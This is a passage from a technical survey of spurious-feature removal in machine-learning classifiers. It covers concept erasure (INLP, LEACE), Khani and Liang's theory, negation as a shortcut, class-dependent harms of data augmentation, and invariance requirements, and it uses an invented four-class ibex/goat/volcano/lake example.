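so as to move every example towards the estimate for its class. If $w_j$ is close to zero, the neuron has nearly the same value for every image and no longer carries information. Finally, they retrain the last layer. The transformation is the same for all classes, so a neuron that it silences is lost to all of them.

On Waterbirds, which has images of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 72.6% to 91.1%, while average accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict hair colour, with gender as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 84.3%, and average accuracy fell by 6.9 points. But neither task has a label for which the removed attribute is core, so these tests cannot show the harm of removing a feature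 that is spurious for one label and core for another.

Li and colleagues also swapped the two CelebA attributes, so that gender became the label and hair colour the spurious attribute. The method again improved worst-group accuracy, from 90.6% to 92.4%. However, each version of the task had its own classifier. A single network predicting both attributes would need to keep information about both.

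### A worked example with four classes

A small invented example shows the problem with a feature that misleads for one label but is essential for another. The example has four equally common classes, and the classifier's only inputs are three yes-or-no features: whether an animal is visible ($A$), whether it has ridged horns ($B$) and whether there is a mountain ($M$). The table gives the share of photographs in each class that have each feature.

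| Feature | Ibex | Goat | Volcano | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: animal | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $B$: ridged horns | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| $M$: mountain, in training | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| $M$: mountain, at test | 10% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The mountain is a core feature for "volcano" and a spurious one for "ibex", and its correlation with the ibex reverses in the test data. Within each class, horns and mountains occur independently.

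If there is an animal, the classifier has to choose between ibex and goat. In the training data, ridged horns multiply the odds of an ibex by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a mountain multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The absence of either feature divides the odds by the same number. The mountain therefore outweighs the horns whenever they disagree, and the best classifier on the training data simply answers "ibex" if there is a mountain and "goat" if there is not. It gets 90% of the ibexes and goats right, and all the volcanoes and lakes:

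$$\frac{90 + 90 + 100 + 100}{4} = 95\%$$

At test, the same rule is right for only 10% of the ibexes and goats, and total accuracy falls to 55%.

Removing $M$ for every label forces the classifier to use the horns to distinguish ibexes from goats, which works 80% of the time in both training and test. But volcanoes and lakes now look identical, since neither has an animal or horns. The classifier can only guess, and on average gets half of them right. Total accuracy is 65%.

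The third option is to withhold $M$ only from the choice between ibex and goat. The classifier then uses the horns for the animals and the mountain for the landscapes.

| Classifier | Ibex and goat: training / test | Volcano and lake | Total: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all features | 90% / 10% | 100% | 95% / 55% |
| $M$ removed for every label | 80% / 80% | 50% | 65% / 65% |
| $M$ withheld from ibex versus goat | 80% / 80% | 100% | 90% / 90% |

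Global removal raises test accuracy from 55% to 65%, so it can look like a success unless someone checks each class separately. But it lowers training accuracy by 30 points. Only five of those points come from losing the shortcut, and the other 25 come from removing the mountain feature for "volcano" and "lake".

The classifier in the last row needs equal mountain weights for "ibex" and "goat", but not weights of zero, because the choice between the two labels depends only on the difference between their logits.

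How much accuracy is lost depends on what else identifies a volcano. Suppose a crater is visible in 60% of the volcano photographs and in no others. Without the mountain, the classifier would recognise those 60% and call the remaining volcanoes lakes. Total accuracy would be (80 + 80 + 60 + 100)/4 = 80%. If every volcano photograph showed a crater, removing the mountain for every label would be as accurate as the class-specific solution.

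### What a projection takes along with the feature

The example assumes that one can delete the mountain without changing the horns. Real methods usually find a feature by its correlations, so they can also remove whatever tends to occur with it.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute from the activations.
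2. Project out the directions that this classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common answer.

In the four-class example, the first round deletes $M$. But a linear classifier can still use ridged horns to predict whether there is a mountain, with 62% accuracy (chance is 50%), because most ibexes have such horns and live on mountains. The next round would therefore start removing the horns, which are the only reliable way to tell an ibex from a goat.

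Ravfogel and colleagues measured how the harm from removing a feature grows with the feature's correlation with the label. Their classifier predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad, and they removed information about whether it was written in African American or Standard American English. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English and gave the sad tweets the complementary share. The gap in the table is the difference between the dialects in how often the classifier recognises a given sentiment.

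| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before / after | Gap before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% / 75% | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% / 74% | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% / 66% | 0.38 / 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% / 67% | 0.45 / 0.15 |

Part of the loss in the last row comes from removing the shortcut, since dialect helps to predict sentiment in such data. But the classifier trained on balanced data still reached 75% after the projection, so the drop to 67% suggests that the method also removed information about sentiment. Projection can also raise accuracy. In predicting a person's profession from a short biography, removing gender raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% with the simpler of two text representations, but lowered it from 80.9% to 75.2% with the other.

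A later method needs only one step. *LEACE* (2023) aims for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the activations have the same average with and without the attribute, or equivalently when every activation has zero covariance with it. The transformation that achieves this with the smallest change is

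$$r' = r - W^{+} P\, W\,(r - \mathbb{E}[r])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the attribute after rescaling.

Linear guardedness is weaker than complete removal. In the four-class example, the covariance of $B$ and $M$ is 0.06 and the variance of $M$ is 0.25, so after LEACE a linear classifier could use only $A$ and $B - 0.24M$. Neither correlates with $M$ across all the photographs. But $B - 0.24M$ is 0 for every lake and −0.24 for every volcano, so a retrained classifier could still separate the two and would score 90% rather than 65%. A difference this small would be less useful in a real network, where activations are noisy.

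*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attribute correlates with the label, a linearly guarded representation must either lose all linear information about the label or still reveal the attribute among examples with the same label.

One test of the harm from removing a feature for every label used chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the label and a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it, as the feature to remove. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score is 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, so that it averages 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, and one way to achieve this is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77. A treated pneumothorax then scores only 0.23, which is closer to the 0 of a healthy patient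 without a tube than to the 1 of an untreated pneumothorax.

Erasing the tube information across all diagnoses lowered a linear classifier's score from 0.907 to 0.731. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with a pneumothorax above a random image without one. Before the erasure, the classifier detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones, and afterwards it detected them less easily. A small nonlinear network's score fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897. When He and colleagues instead removed the tube information within each diagnosis, the linear classifier scored 0.865. The tube is not part of a pneumothorax or of a healthy lung, so a double role cannot explain these losses.

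A projection designed to preserve task-relevant information may not help. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces one that removes an attribute while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label. But it also proves that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if the last layer is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The method can therefore make a difference only when the last layer stays fixed or is trained with such a penalty.

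### When no label needs the feature

Khani and Liang found a cost that remains even when the removal is perfectly clean. In their linear model, the core features $z$ fully determine both the target $y$, which is a number, and the spurious feature $s$:

$$y = \theta^{\star\top} z, \qquad s = \beta^{\star\top} z$$

There is no noise, so $s$ adds no information that $z$ lacks. The core features are fully visible, unlike the matchstick hidden by its flame, and removing $s$ leaves them unchanged.

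The training set has fewer examples than features, so many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in simple models. They compare a core model, which uses only $z$, with a full model, which also uses $s$.

Their simplest case has two core features and one training example. The true target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$ for some number $\alpha$. The training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

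| | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Weight for $s$ | – | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction for a new example | $2z_1$ | $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$ |

The full model splits the weight between $z_1$ and $s$ because this gives a smaller sum of squares. The split also gives $z_2$ an effective weight of $\alpha$, although $z_2$ was zero in the training example. The correct weight for $z_2$ is 2, and the core model gives it a weight of 0. Removing $s$ therefore increases the error when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, and reduces it when $\alpha$ is outside this range.

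Proposition 1 generalises this result. Split each vector of true weights into a part in the directions that the training examples cover and a part in the unseen directions, so that $\theta^\star = \theta_c + \theta_u$ and $\beta^\star = \beta_c + \beta_u$. The full model gives $s$ the weight

$$\hat w = \frac{\theta_c^\top\beta_c}{1+\beta_c^\top\beta_c}$$

On a new example, the core model is wrong by $\theta_u^\top z$ and the full model by $(\theta_u - \hat w\beta_u)^\top z$. With $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ on the test data, squaring and averaging gives

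$$\text{Error}_{\text{full}} - \text{Error}_{\text{core}} = \hat w^2\,\beta_u^\top\Sigma\beta_u - 2\hat w\,\beta_u^\top\Sigma\theta_u$$

Removing $s$ increases the error exactly when this difference is negative. That requires $\hat w$ and $\beta_u^\top\Sigma\theta_u$ to have the same sign, and

$$|\hat w| < \frac{2\,|\beta_u^\top\Sigma\theta_u|}{\beta_u^\top\Sigma\beta_u}$$

The spurious feature helps if it relates to the target similarly in the seen and unseen directions, and if its weight is not too large. It then serves as a guess about the directions the training data don't cover.

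The matrix $\Sigma$ can describe a single group of people or images, so removing the same feature can help one group and hurt another. For example, let $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, with one training example that contains only $z_1$. The full model then predicts $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. Its coefficient on $z_2$ is correct, but its coefficient on $z_3$ is further from the true value than that of the core model, which ignores both variables. Removing $s$ therefore hurts groups that vary mainly in $z_2$ and helps those that vary mainly in $z_3$.

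### Why balanced data do not settle the matter

A common remedy is to balance the data so that the spurious feature $s$ no longer predicts the label $y$. Khani and Liang prove that balancing does not determine whether removing the feature helps. Unless $y$ is an exact multiple of $s$, the values of $s$ and $y$ alone are never enough to tell whether removal will help.

In one of the paper's examples, $y = z_1 + z_3$ and $s = z_1 + z_2 - z_3 - z_4$. The training data are $z = (1,0,0,0)$, with $y = 1$, and $z = (0,1,0,0)$, with $y = 0$. Both have $s = 1$, so $s$ doesn't help predict $y$. The full model still gives $s$ a weight of 1/3, because this reduces the sum of its squared weights. The table compares the two models on two test sets with the same values of $s$ and $y$ as the training data. Only the first test set is from the paper.

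| Test set | $z$ | $s$ | $y$ | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| First | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Second | (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The core model has a total squared error of 1 on each set. The full model's error is 17/9 on the first set and 4/9 on the second, so removing $s$ lowers the error on the first set and raises it on the second. The sets differ only in the core features, and balancing $s$ against $y$ does not control those.

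Removing one spurious feature can also increase the model's reliance on another. If two such features each carry part of the weight, the model shifts some of the removed feature's weight to the one that remains. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the weight of the remaining feature rises from 2/3 to 1.

### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then tested nonlinear networks. On CelebA, the label was whether a person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wears earrings. Both models received the photograph as input, but only the full model also received the earrings label. They trained both models on 1,000 labelled examples.

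| Group | Share of data | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| **All** | **100%** | **83.5%** | **82.5%** |

Removal lowered overall accuracy by only one point, but the effect on individual groups ranged from a gain of 26 points to a loss of 11. The groups that gained were those in which earrings are misleading. The full model was also fragile. Its accuracy was 66.7% when a prediction counted as correct only if it was right both with and without the earrings label. The core model does not use that label, so its accuracy stayed at 82.5%.

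The second test used comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, with 17 words for groups of people as the spurious features. Replacing these words with a placeholder lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0% but made it much more even across the words. The largest difference in accuracy between two of the words fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among non-toxic ones. For the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments but fell by 40 on toxic ones.

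The comments are a less clean test of the theory than the photographs. Some comments are insulting only because of the group they mention, so the words for that group can be part of what makes a comment toxic. Khani and Liang also found biased labels, such as "toxic" for a comment that merely called a user gay. In both cases, removing the words takes away information about the label, which doesn't happen in the theory.

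More data can reduce the loss of accuracy that the theory describes. In a third test, with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the full model to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then added these to the core model's training data. In the linear setting, with enough examples, the new model makes the same predictions as the full model without using $s$. On CelebA, this method recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 83.2%.

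None of this would help in the four-class example, because a classifier without the mountain feature has no information that distinguishes a volcano from a lake, however many photographs it is trained on. The core model in Khani and Liang's setting, by contrast, has all the information it needs and lacks only the data to learn how to use it.

### Negation as a shortcut and a necessity

In language, a feature can be both misleading and necessary for the same label. Negation is one of the cues for "contradicts" in the UNMASK tests. It became a shortcut because the crowd workers who wrote the training examples often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence.

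A classifier still has to handle negation. "The shop is not open" contradicts "The shop is open" but follows from "The shop is closed". Removing "not" reverses both answers, so a classifier that cannot detect the word cannot distinguish the sentence with "not" from the one without it.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label. They count any feature that is not fully sufficient as spurious. This would include the mountain for "volcano", as would the condition that Neuhaus and colleagues use. They then distinguish irrelevant spurious features, which have low necessity,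 from necessary ones.

To estimate necessity, the researchers used a language model to replace features in a sample of 20 examples, then labeled the new versions themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap (when the two sentences share most of their words), and 0 for "!!", which they had added to some sentences as an artificial shortcut.

The main test of removal compared word overlap with "!!". The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature did not predict the label, then applied INLP to its representation. After each round, they trained new linear classifiers to detect the feature and to perform the original task. Removing most of the information about word overlap took about 300 rounds. At the same point, task accuracy dropped sharply on the hardest group, sentences that share most of their words but do not follow from each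 other. Removing "!!" barely affected accuracy. In a further test with negation, accuracy held up better than with word overlap but eventually dropped suddenly.

These results fit the idea that removing a necessary feature destroys the combinations that depend on it, such as "not" together with "open". But each round of INLP removes a direction from a representation with only 1,024 dimensions, so some of the loss after 300 rounds may come from removing so many directions rather than this feature in particular.

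Li and colleagues' results also support this. Their transformation raised worst-group accuracy from 68.1% to 73.1% on a benchmark where negation is the spurious attribute, compared with gains of 18 to 37 points on their three other main benchmarks. A method that leaves the feature in place and focuses training on the worst-performing groups reached 77.7% on the negation benchmark, but it can only be used when the group of each training example is known.

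Sorting features by label does not fully solve the problem of negation. A classifier can use the mountain for "volcano", where it helps, and ignore it for "ibex", where it misleads. But "not" can be necessary or misleading for the same label, "contradiction", depending on the other words. If the classifier ignored "not" only for that label, it still could not recognise the contradiction about the shop.

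## Data augmentation that ignores differences between classes

Most image classifiers go through a partial form of global removal during ordinary training. Data augmentation changes each training photograph at random every time the network sees it, for example by cropping it, rotating it or shifting its colours, but keeps the label. ERM then becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

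where $T$ is a random transformation. To keep this loss low, the network has to give the same answer for every version of a picture, so it learns to ignore whatever $T$ changes. Developers usually apply the same transformations to every class.

Random colour shifts suit the class "sports car", because cars come in many colours. The same shifts suit "lemon" and "orange" less well, because colour helps to tell the two fruits apart. Rotation causes the same problem with handwritten digits, because a 0 turned upside down is still a 0 but a 6 becomes a 9.

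Average accuracy can hide the damage. Suppose a network trained without rotation gets 85% of every digit right. With rotation through the full circle, it gets 99% of eight digits right but has to guess between 6 and 9, much as the classifier in the four-class example had to guess between volcanoes and lakes. Its average accuracy is

$$\frac{8 \times 99 + 2 \times 50}{10} = 89.2\%$$

A developer who looks only at average accuracy will keep the rotation, even though accuracy on 6 and 9 has fallen by 35 points. Rotating the digits by at most 15 degrees would do less harm, because a network could still tell a 6 from a 9.

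### The best transformation differs by class

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, asked which transformations match the ways in which photographs of a class really differ. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the same class, transformed the second, and measured whether this made the pair more alike:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{sim}\big(r(x_1),\, r(T(x_2))\big) - \text{sim}\big(r(x_1),\, r(x_2)\big)}{\text{sim}\big(r(x_1),\, r(x_2)\big)}$$

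Here $r$ is the list of penultimate-layer activations and sim is the cosine similarity. The best single transformation for all classes raised similarity by 0.02%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Choosing the best one separately for each class raised it by 3.36% on average.

Part of that gain may come from picking the best of many transformations. But the best transformations tended to be similar for related classes, which chance would not explain. Rotation, for example, worked well for velvet, wool and handkerchiefs, which have no usual orientation. Of the best transformations, 78% changed appearance, such as colour, and 22% changed geometry.

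This measures how photographs vary, and a transformation that makes two photographs more alike need not improve accuracy when used in training.

### Classes that lose accuracy

The most common augmentation is the random resized crop, which cuts out a random rectangle, usually between 8% and 100% of the image, and resizes it to a standard size. This makes an object's size and position less informative and can cut away the object or its surroundings, whereas a colour shift targets one attribute.

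Bouchacourt and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks with these crops and five without, then compared each network in the first group with each in the second. The crops raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, but they lowered accuracy for an average of 12.3% of the classes per comparison. Some of these losses were noise, and only 17 classes lost accuracy in more than 70% of the 25 comparisons. The largest losses were 22 points for "cassette player", 21 for "maillot" (a swimsuit) and 14 for "academic gown".

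Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, varied crop strength by changing the smallest share of the image a crop could keep, and trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each setting. As the minimum share fell from 100% to 8%, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

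Their explanation is that a crop can destroy the evidence for one label and leave it intact for another. They tested six trained networks on cropped photographs. Some classes remained recognisable with only 8% of the image, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone. They also proved that if a transformation changes an image's true label and the network still fits all the training labels, the network must learn something false.

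But the same study also found uneven effects across classes from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that does not depend on image content. For 2.6% of classes, a statistical test at 99% confidence rejected the hypothesis that cropping helps. For weight decay, the figure was 15.3%. Uneven losses alone therefore don't show that training has removed a particular visual attribute. The losses also depend on the network, since the test found no classes where it could reject the hypothesis for cropping with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design.

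### How much of the loss comes from the labels?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment and scored the networks against both ImageNet's original labels and the corrected labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, which can list several classes for one photograph. When they used the corrected labels, they counted any listed class as a correct answer.

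Under the corrected labels, the average accuracy loss for the 50 classes that had lost the most under the original labels shrank from five percentage points to one. The number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. For "barn spider", the strongest crops gave the worst accuracy under the original labels and the best under the corrected ones.

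Kirichenko and colleagues then sorted the confusions that became more common with strong crops into types. They left out animals, whose labels contain more errors, and looked at the classes that lost the most accuracy under either set of labels. The table gives an example of each type. The last column is the share of photographs showing both objects, out of those showing at least one.

| Type of confusion | Share of confusions | Example | Increase in confusion | Overlap |
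|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | mailbag labelled "purse" | 12.8 points | 6% |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | academic gown labelled "mortarboard" | 18.4 points | 50% |
| Nearly identical classes | 16% | sunglass labelled "sunglasses" | 13.0 points | 81% |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel labelled "pillow" | 4.4 points | 0% |

Better labels removed four-fifths of the loss, yet most of the confusions are between distinct objects. Both can be true because the two figures measure different things. The 53% is a share of confused pairs, whatever the size of the loss, and the pairs include classes chosen because they still lose accuracy under the corrected labels. The fall from five points to one covers only the 50 classes that did worst under the original labels. Selecting classes by one measure tends to make their losses look smaller on another.

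The mortarboard, the flat cap worn with an academic gown, is a core feature for the label "mortarboard" and a spurious one for "academic gown". Cropping a photograph labelled "academic gown" can leave only the cap, which trains the network to give that label to a cap alone. Kirichenko and colleagues expect this to bias the network towards "academic gown", but in their results strong crops had the opposite effect, making it label more gowns "mortarboard" and fewer mortarboards "academic gown". The crops clearly affected the choice between the two labels, but this explanation does not account for the direction of the change.

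### Lost features or a shifted boundary

The relabelling is a serious objection to the view that these losses come from destroyed core features. If a photograph shows both a gown and a cap, a network that switches its answer from one to the other may still recognise both. Evidence from "thresher" and "harvester", two farm machines that rarely share a photograph, also supports this objection. Strong crops raised the share of threshers labelled "harvester" by 6.6 points but lowered the share of harvesters labelled "thresher" by 16.4 points. If the network had lost the features that separate the two machines, both errors should have become more common. It seems instead to have moved the boundary between the classes.

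But the corrected labels can also hide a real loss. A network that could no longer recognise gowns, and predicted "mortarboard" whenever the cap appeared, would still be marked correct on every photograph that shows both.

The best evidence that the shared representation itself loses information comes from a transfer experiment by Balestriero and colleagues. They trained networks on ImageNet with different crop strengths, then replaced the last layer with a new one trained on iNaturalist, which has photographs of 10,000 species, and kept the other layers frozen. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% as the crops used on ImageNet became stronger. The new last layer could use any feature in the activations, so a shifted boundary between two ImageNet classes cannot explain the drop. But this species is only one of 10,000 and was picked as an illustration, and the relabelling study did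 not cover iNaturalist.

Data sets with one object per picture avoid the problem of overlapping objects. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of single items of clothing. Accuracy on "coat" began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10% of the picture's height and width, and was close to zero at 43%. Accuracy on "sandal" was highest, at 99.4%, when crops removed 36%. A transformer, Swin, showed the same pattern but lost accuracy on coats only when crops removed more of the picture. The collapse may also be partly due to a difference between the training and test pictures. At each setting, every training picture had the same crop size while the test pictures were whole, so the network had never been trained on a complete coat.

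Changing colour tests the effect of one visual attribute more directly. Kirichenko and colleagues added mild random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue to the crops. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 points and most classes gained, but many lost accuracy. The new confusions were often between classes that differ in colour or texture. One would expect this pattern if the network had learned to rely less on colour. Stronger colour changes lowered average accuracy.

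Augmentation may also reduce a model's sensitivity to a feature less than intended. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured how much a model's activations change after an image is transformed. Standard augmentation made the activations only slightly less sensitive to an object's position and barely changed their sensitivity to its size. Most of the measured invariance came from training on the photographs themselves.

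Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network trained with strong crops would help show whether the network still has the features needed to separate each confused pair of classes. If accuracy recovered, the features were still there. Kirichenko and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they trained a finished network for five more rounds with milder crops for ten classes. Accuracy on the affected classes fell slightly, from 53.9% to 53.4%. They suspect that the network had memorised the training photographs, in which case the result is weak evidence about its features.

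### Choosing augmentation for each class

If the right transformation depends on the class, an obvious remedy is to learn one for each. Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021), in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, extended Augerino, a method that learns how strongly to transform the training images. Their version learns a separate range $\theta_k$ for each of $K$ classes. For an image of class $k$, the loss is

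$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim \theta_k}\Big[\ell\big(f(T(x)),\, k\big)\Big] - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|\theta_j\|^2$$

The second term rewards wide ranges, and the first stops a range from growing once the transformations cause too many mistakes. At test time the class is unknown, so the network first predicts it from the unchanged image. It then averages its predictions over several copies of the image, transformed within the range for the predicted class.

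In the main test, handwritten digits appeared at any angle, except for 6 and 9, which turned by at most 45 degrees. The original Augerino learned a single range of about 120 degrees either way, wide enough to confuse the two. Separate ranges raised accuracy from 96.90% to 97.49%, or 59 more correct answers per 10,000 digits. In the three other experiments, they lowered it:

| Images | One range for all classes | One range per class |
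|---|---|---|
| Digits, with 6 and 9 rotated less | 96.90% | 97.49% |
| Digits, with smaller rotations that vary by class | 98.55% | 98.18% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, with brightness changed in half the classes | 77.27% | 73.39% |
| Ten CIFAR-100 classes, unaltered photographs | 77.6% | 72.5% |

The shared range turned one class into another only in the first experiment. In the others, transforming a class more than necessary seems to have done little harm, so separate ranges had little to correct. Bouchacourt and colleagues also tried tailoring augmentation to each class on ImageNet and found no significant gain, although they cite work from 2016 in which this had helped with handwritten digits.

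Balestriero and colleagues tried a simpler remedy and stopped cropping photographs from the classes that cropping harms. Accuracy on those classes still fell as the crops for the other classes became stronger, so leaving one class's photographs uncropped does not protect the features that class shares with others.

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this remedy changed the wrong classes. A heavily cropped photograph of a car can look like a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels "car". Cropping cars less should therefore improve accuracy on wheels. They identified the classes whose labels the network wrongly gave more often under strong crops. For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength with the fewest total errors, counting both wrong uses of the label and missed objects. The table compares the options by the smallest share of the image that a crop could keep.

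| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Milder for every class (60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the affected classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjustment recovered nearly half of the accuracy that milder crops would have restored to the affected classes, and it barely lowered accuracy on the others. It also raised accuracy by about 1.5 points under the corrected labels, so the gain does not come only from guessing which valid label ImageNet uses. The researchers apparently chose the crop strengths on the same images they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

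Leaving the affected classes uncropped lowered their accuracy by 11 points. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that when only some classes are cropped, the apparent size of an object becomes a clue to its label. Augmentation that differs by class can then create a new spurious feature.

The problem also occurs with augmentations other than cropping and colour changes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines it for methods that combine two training images into one.

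Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, leave the augmentation unchanged and give more weight to classes with low accuracy. After each pass through the training data, they multiply the weight of class $i$ by $e^{-\tau v_i}$, where $v_i$ is that class's accuracy and $\tau$ controls how fast the weights change. They then rescale the weights and keep each above a minimum. On ImageNet, accuracy on the worst tenth of classes rose from 35.9% to 36.7%, while average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.6%.

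They also found that cropping can make accuracy more even across classes. With ordinary training on ImageNet, it narrowed the range of class accuracies by three points, though individual classes can still lose accuracy. The reweighting does not depend on why a class does badly, so "academic gown" would get the same extra weight whether the network had lost a core feature or was correctly naming the cap.

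## What invariance across environments can and cannot require

Random crops and colour shifts teach a network to ignore changes that a developer chose in advance. Other methods compare environments to find what the network should ignore. If mountains appear with ibexes in one region and with goats in another, the comparison should show that mountains don't reliably indicate either animal. Whether the network can still use mountain features to recognise volcanoes depends on exactly what the method requires to stay the same across environments.

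We can check this by arithmetic in the four-class example. Suppose its training data come from the north and its test data from the south. The regions differ only in how often ibexes and goats appear with the mountain ($M$). In the north, $M$ appears with 90% of ibexes and 10% of goats, and in the south with 10% of ibexes and 90% of goats. As before, $A$ records whether an animal is visible and $B$ whether it has ridged horns.

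Let $\Phi$ be the representation, meaning everything the final classifier gets to see of a photograph. It can contain all three features, or it can leave out $M$, which gives 65% accuracy in both regions. It can also pass the mountain on only when there is no animal:

$$\Phi_{\text{gated}} = \big(A,\; B,\; (1-A)\,M\big)$$

The last entry is 0 for every ibex and goat and $M$ for every landscape. This gated representation gives 90% accuracy in both regions.

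### Independence from the mountain

The simplest requirement is that the representation reveal nothing about the mountain:

$$\Phi \perp M, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(\Phi \mid M=1) = P(\Phi \mid M=0)$$

This conflicts with recognising volcanoes. The classifier would have to answer "volcano" equally often for photographs with and without a mountain, but no photograph without a mountain shows a volcano. Since half of all photographs have a mountain, at least half of its "volcano" answers would be wrong.

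Better features would not help much. In the north, the photographs with a mountain are 45% ibexes, 5% goats and 50% volcanoes, and those without are 5% ibexes, 45% goats and 50% lakes. Even a classifier that knew every correct answer, and departed from it only as far as the requirement forces it to, could not exceed

$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\sum_y \min\big\{P(y\mid M=1),\,P(y\mid M=0)\big\}\Big) = \tfrac12\,(1+0.05+0.05) = 55\%$$

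Dropping $M$ does not satisfy the requirement either. In the north, 37% of the photographs with a mountain show ridged horns, compared with 13% of those without, so the horns are correlated with the mountain and must be dropped too. With only $A$ left, accuracy is 50%. Pooling the two regions in equal parts cancels the correlation between horns and mountains, so the horns are allowed and accuracy returns to 65%.

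### Independence within each class

A weaker requirement compares only photographs that have the same label $Y$:

$$\Phi \perp M \mid Y$$

Every volcano photograph has a mountain. There are no volcano photographs without one to compare them with, so the invariance requirement doesn't limit how the representation treats volcanoes. The same goes for lakes, so the requirement constrains only how the representation treats ibexes and goats. The gated representation satisfies it because 80% of ibexes have ridged horns whether or not they stand on a mountain. Accuracy can therefore reach 90%.

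This result breaks down if just 10% of the lake photographs show a mountain on the far shore. The mountain then varies within the class "lake", so the representation has to treat lakes with and without a mountain alike. Nothing else separates lakes from volcanoes in the example, so the classifier has to guess between them again, and accuracy falls back to 65%. The gated classifier would still be right 87.5% of the time. Real lakes often have mountains behind them, so the exact requirement would often remove the core feature for volcanoes.

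### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, does not need anyone to name the mountain. It needs only to know which environment each photograph comes from. It looks for a representation on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

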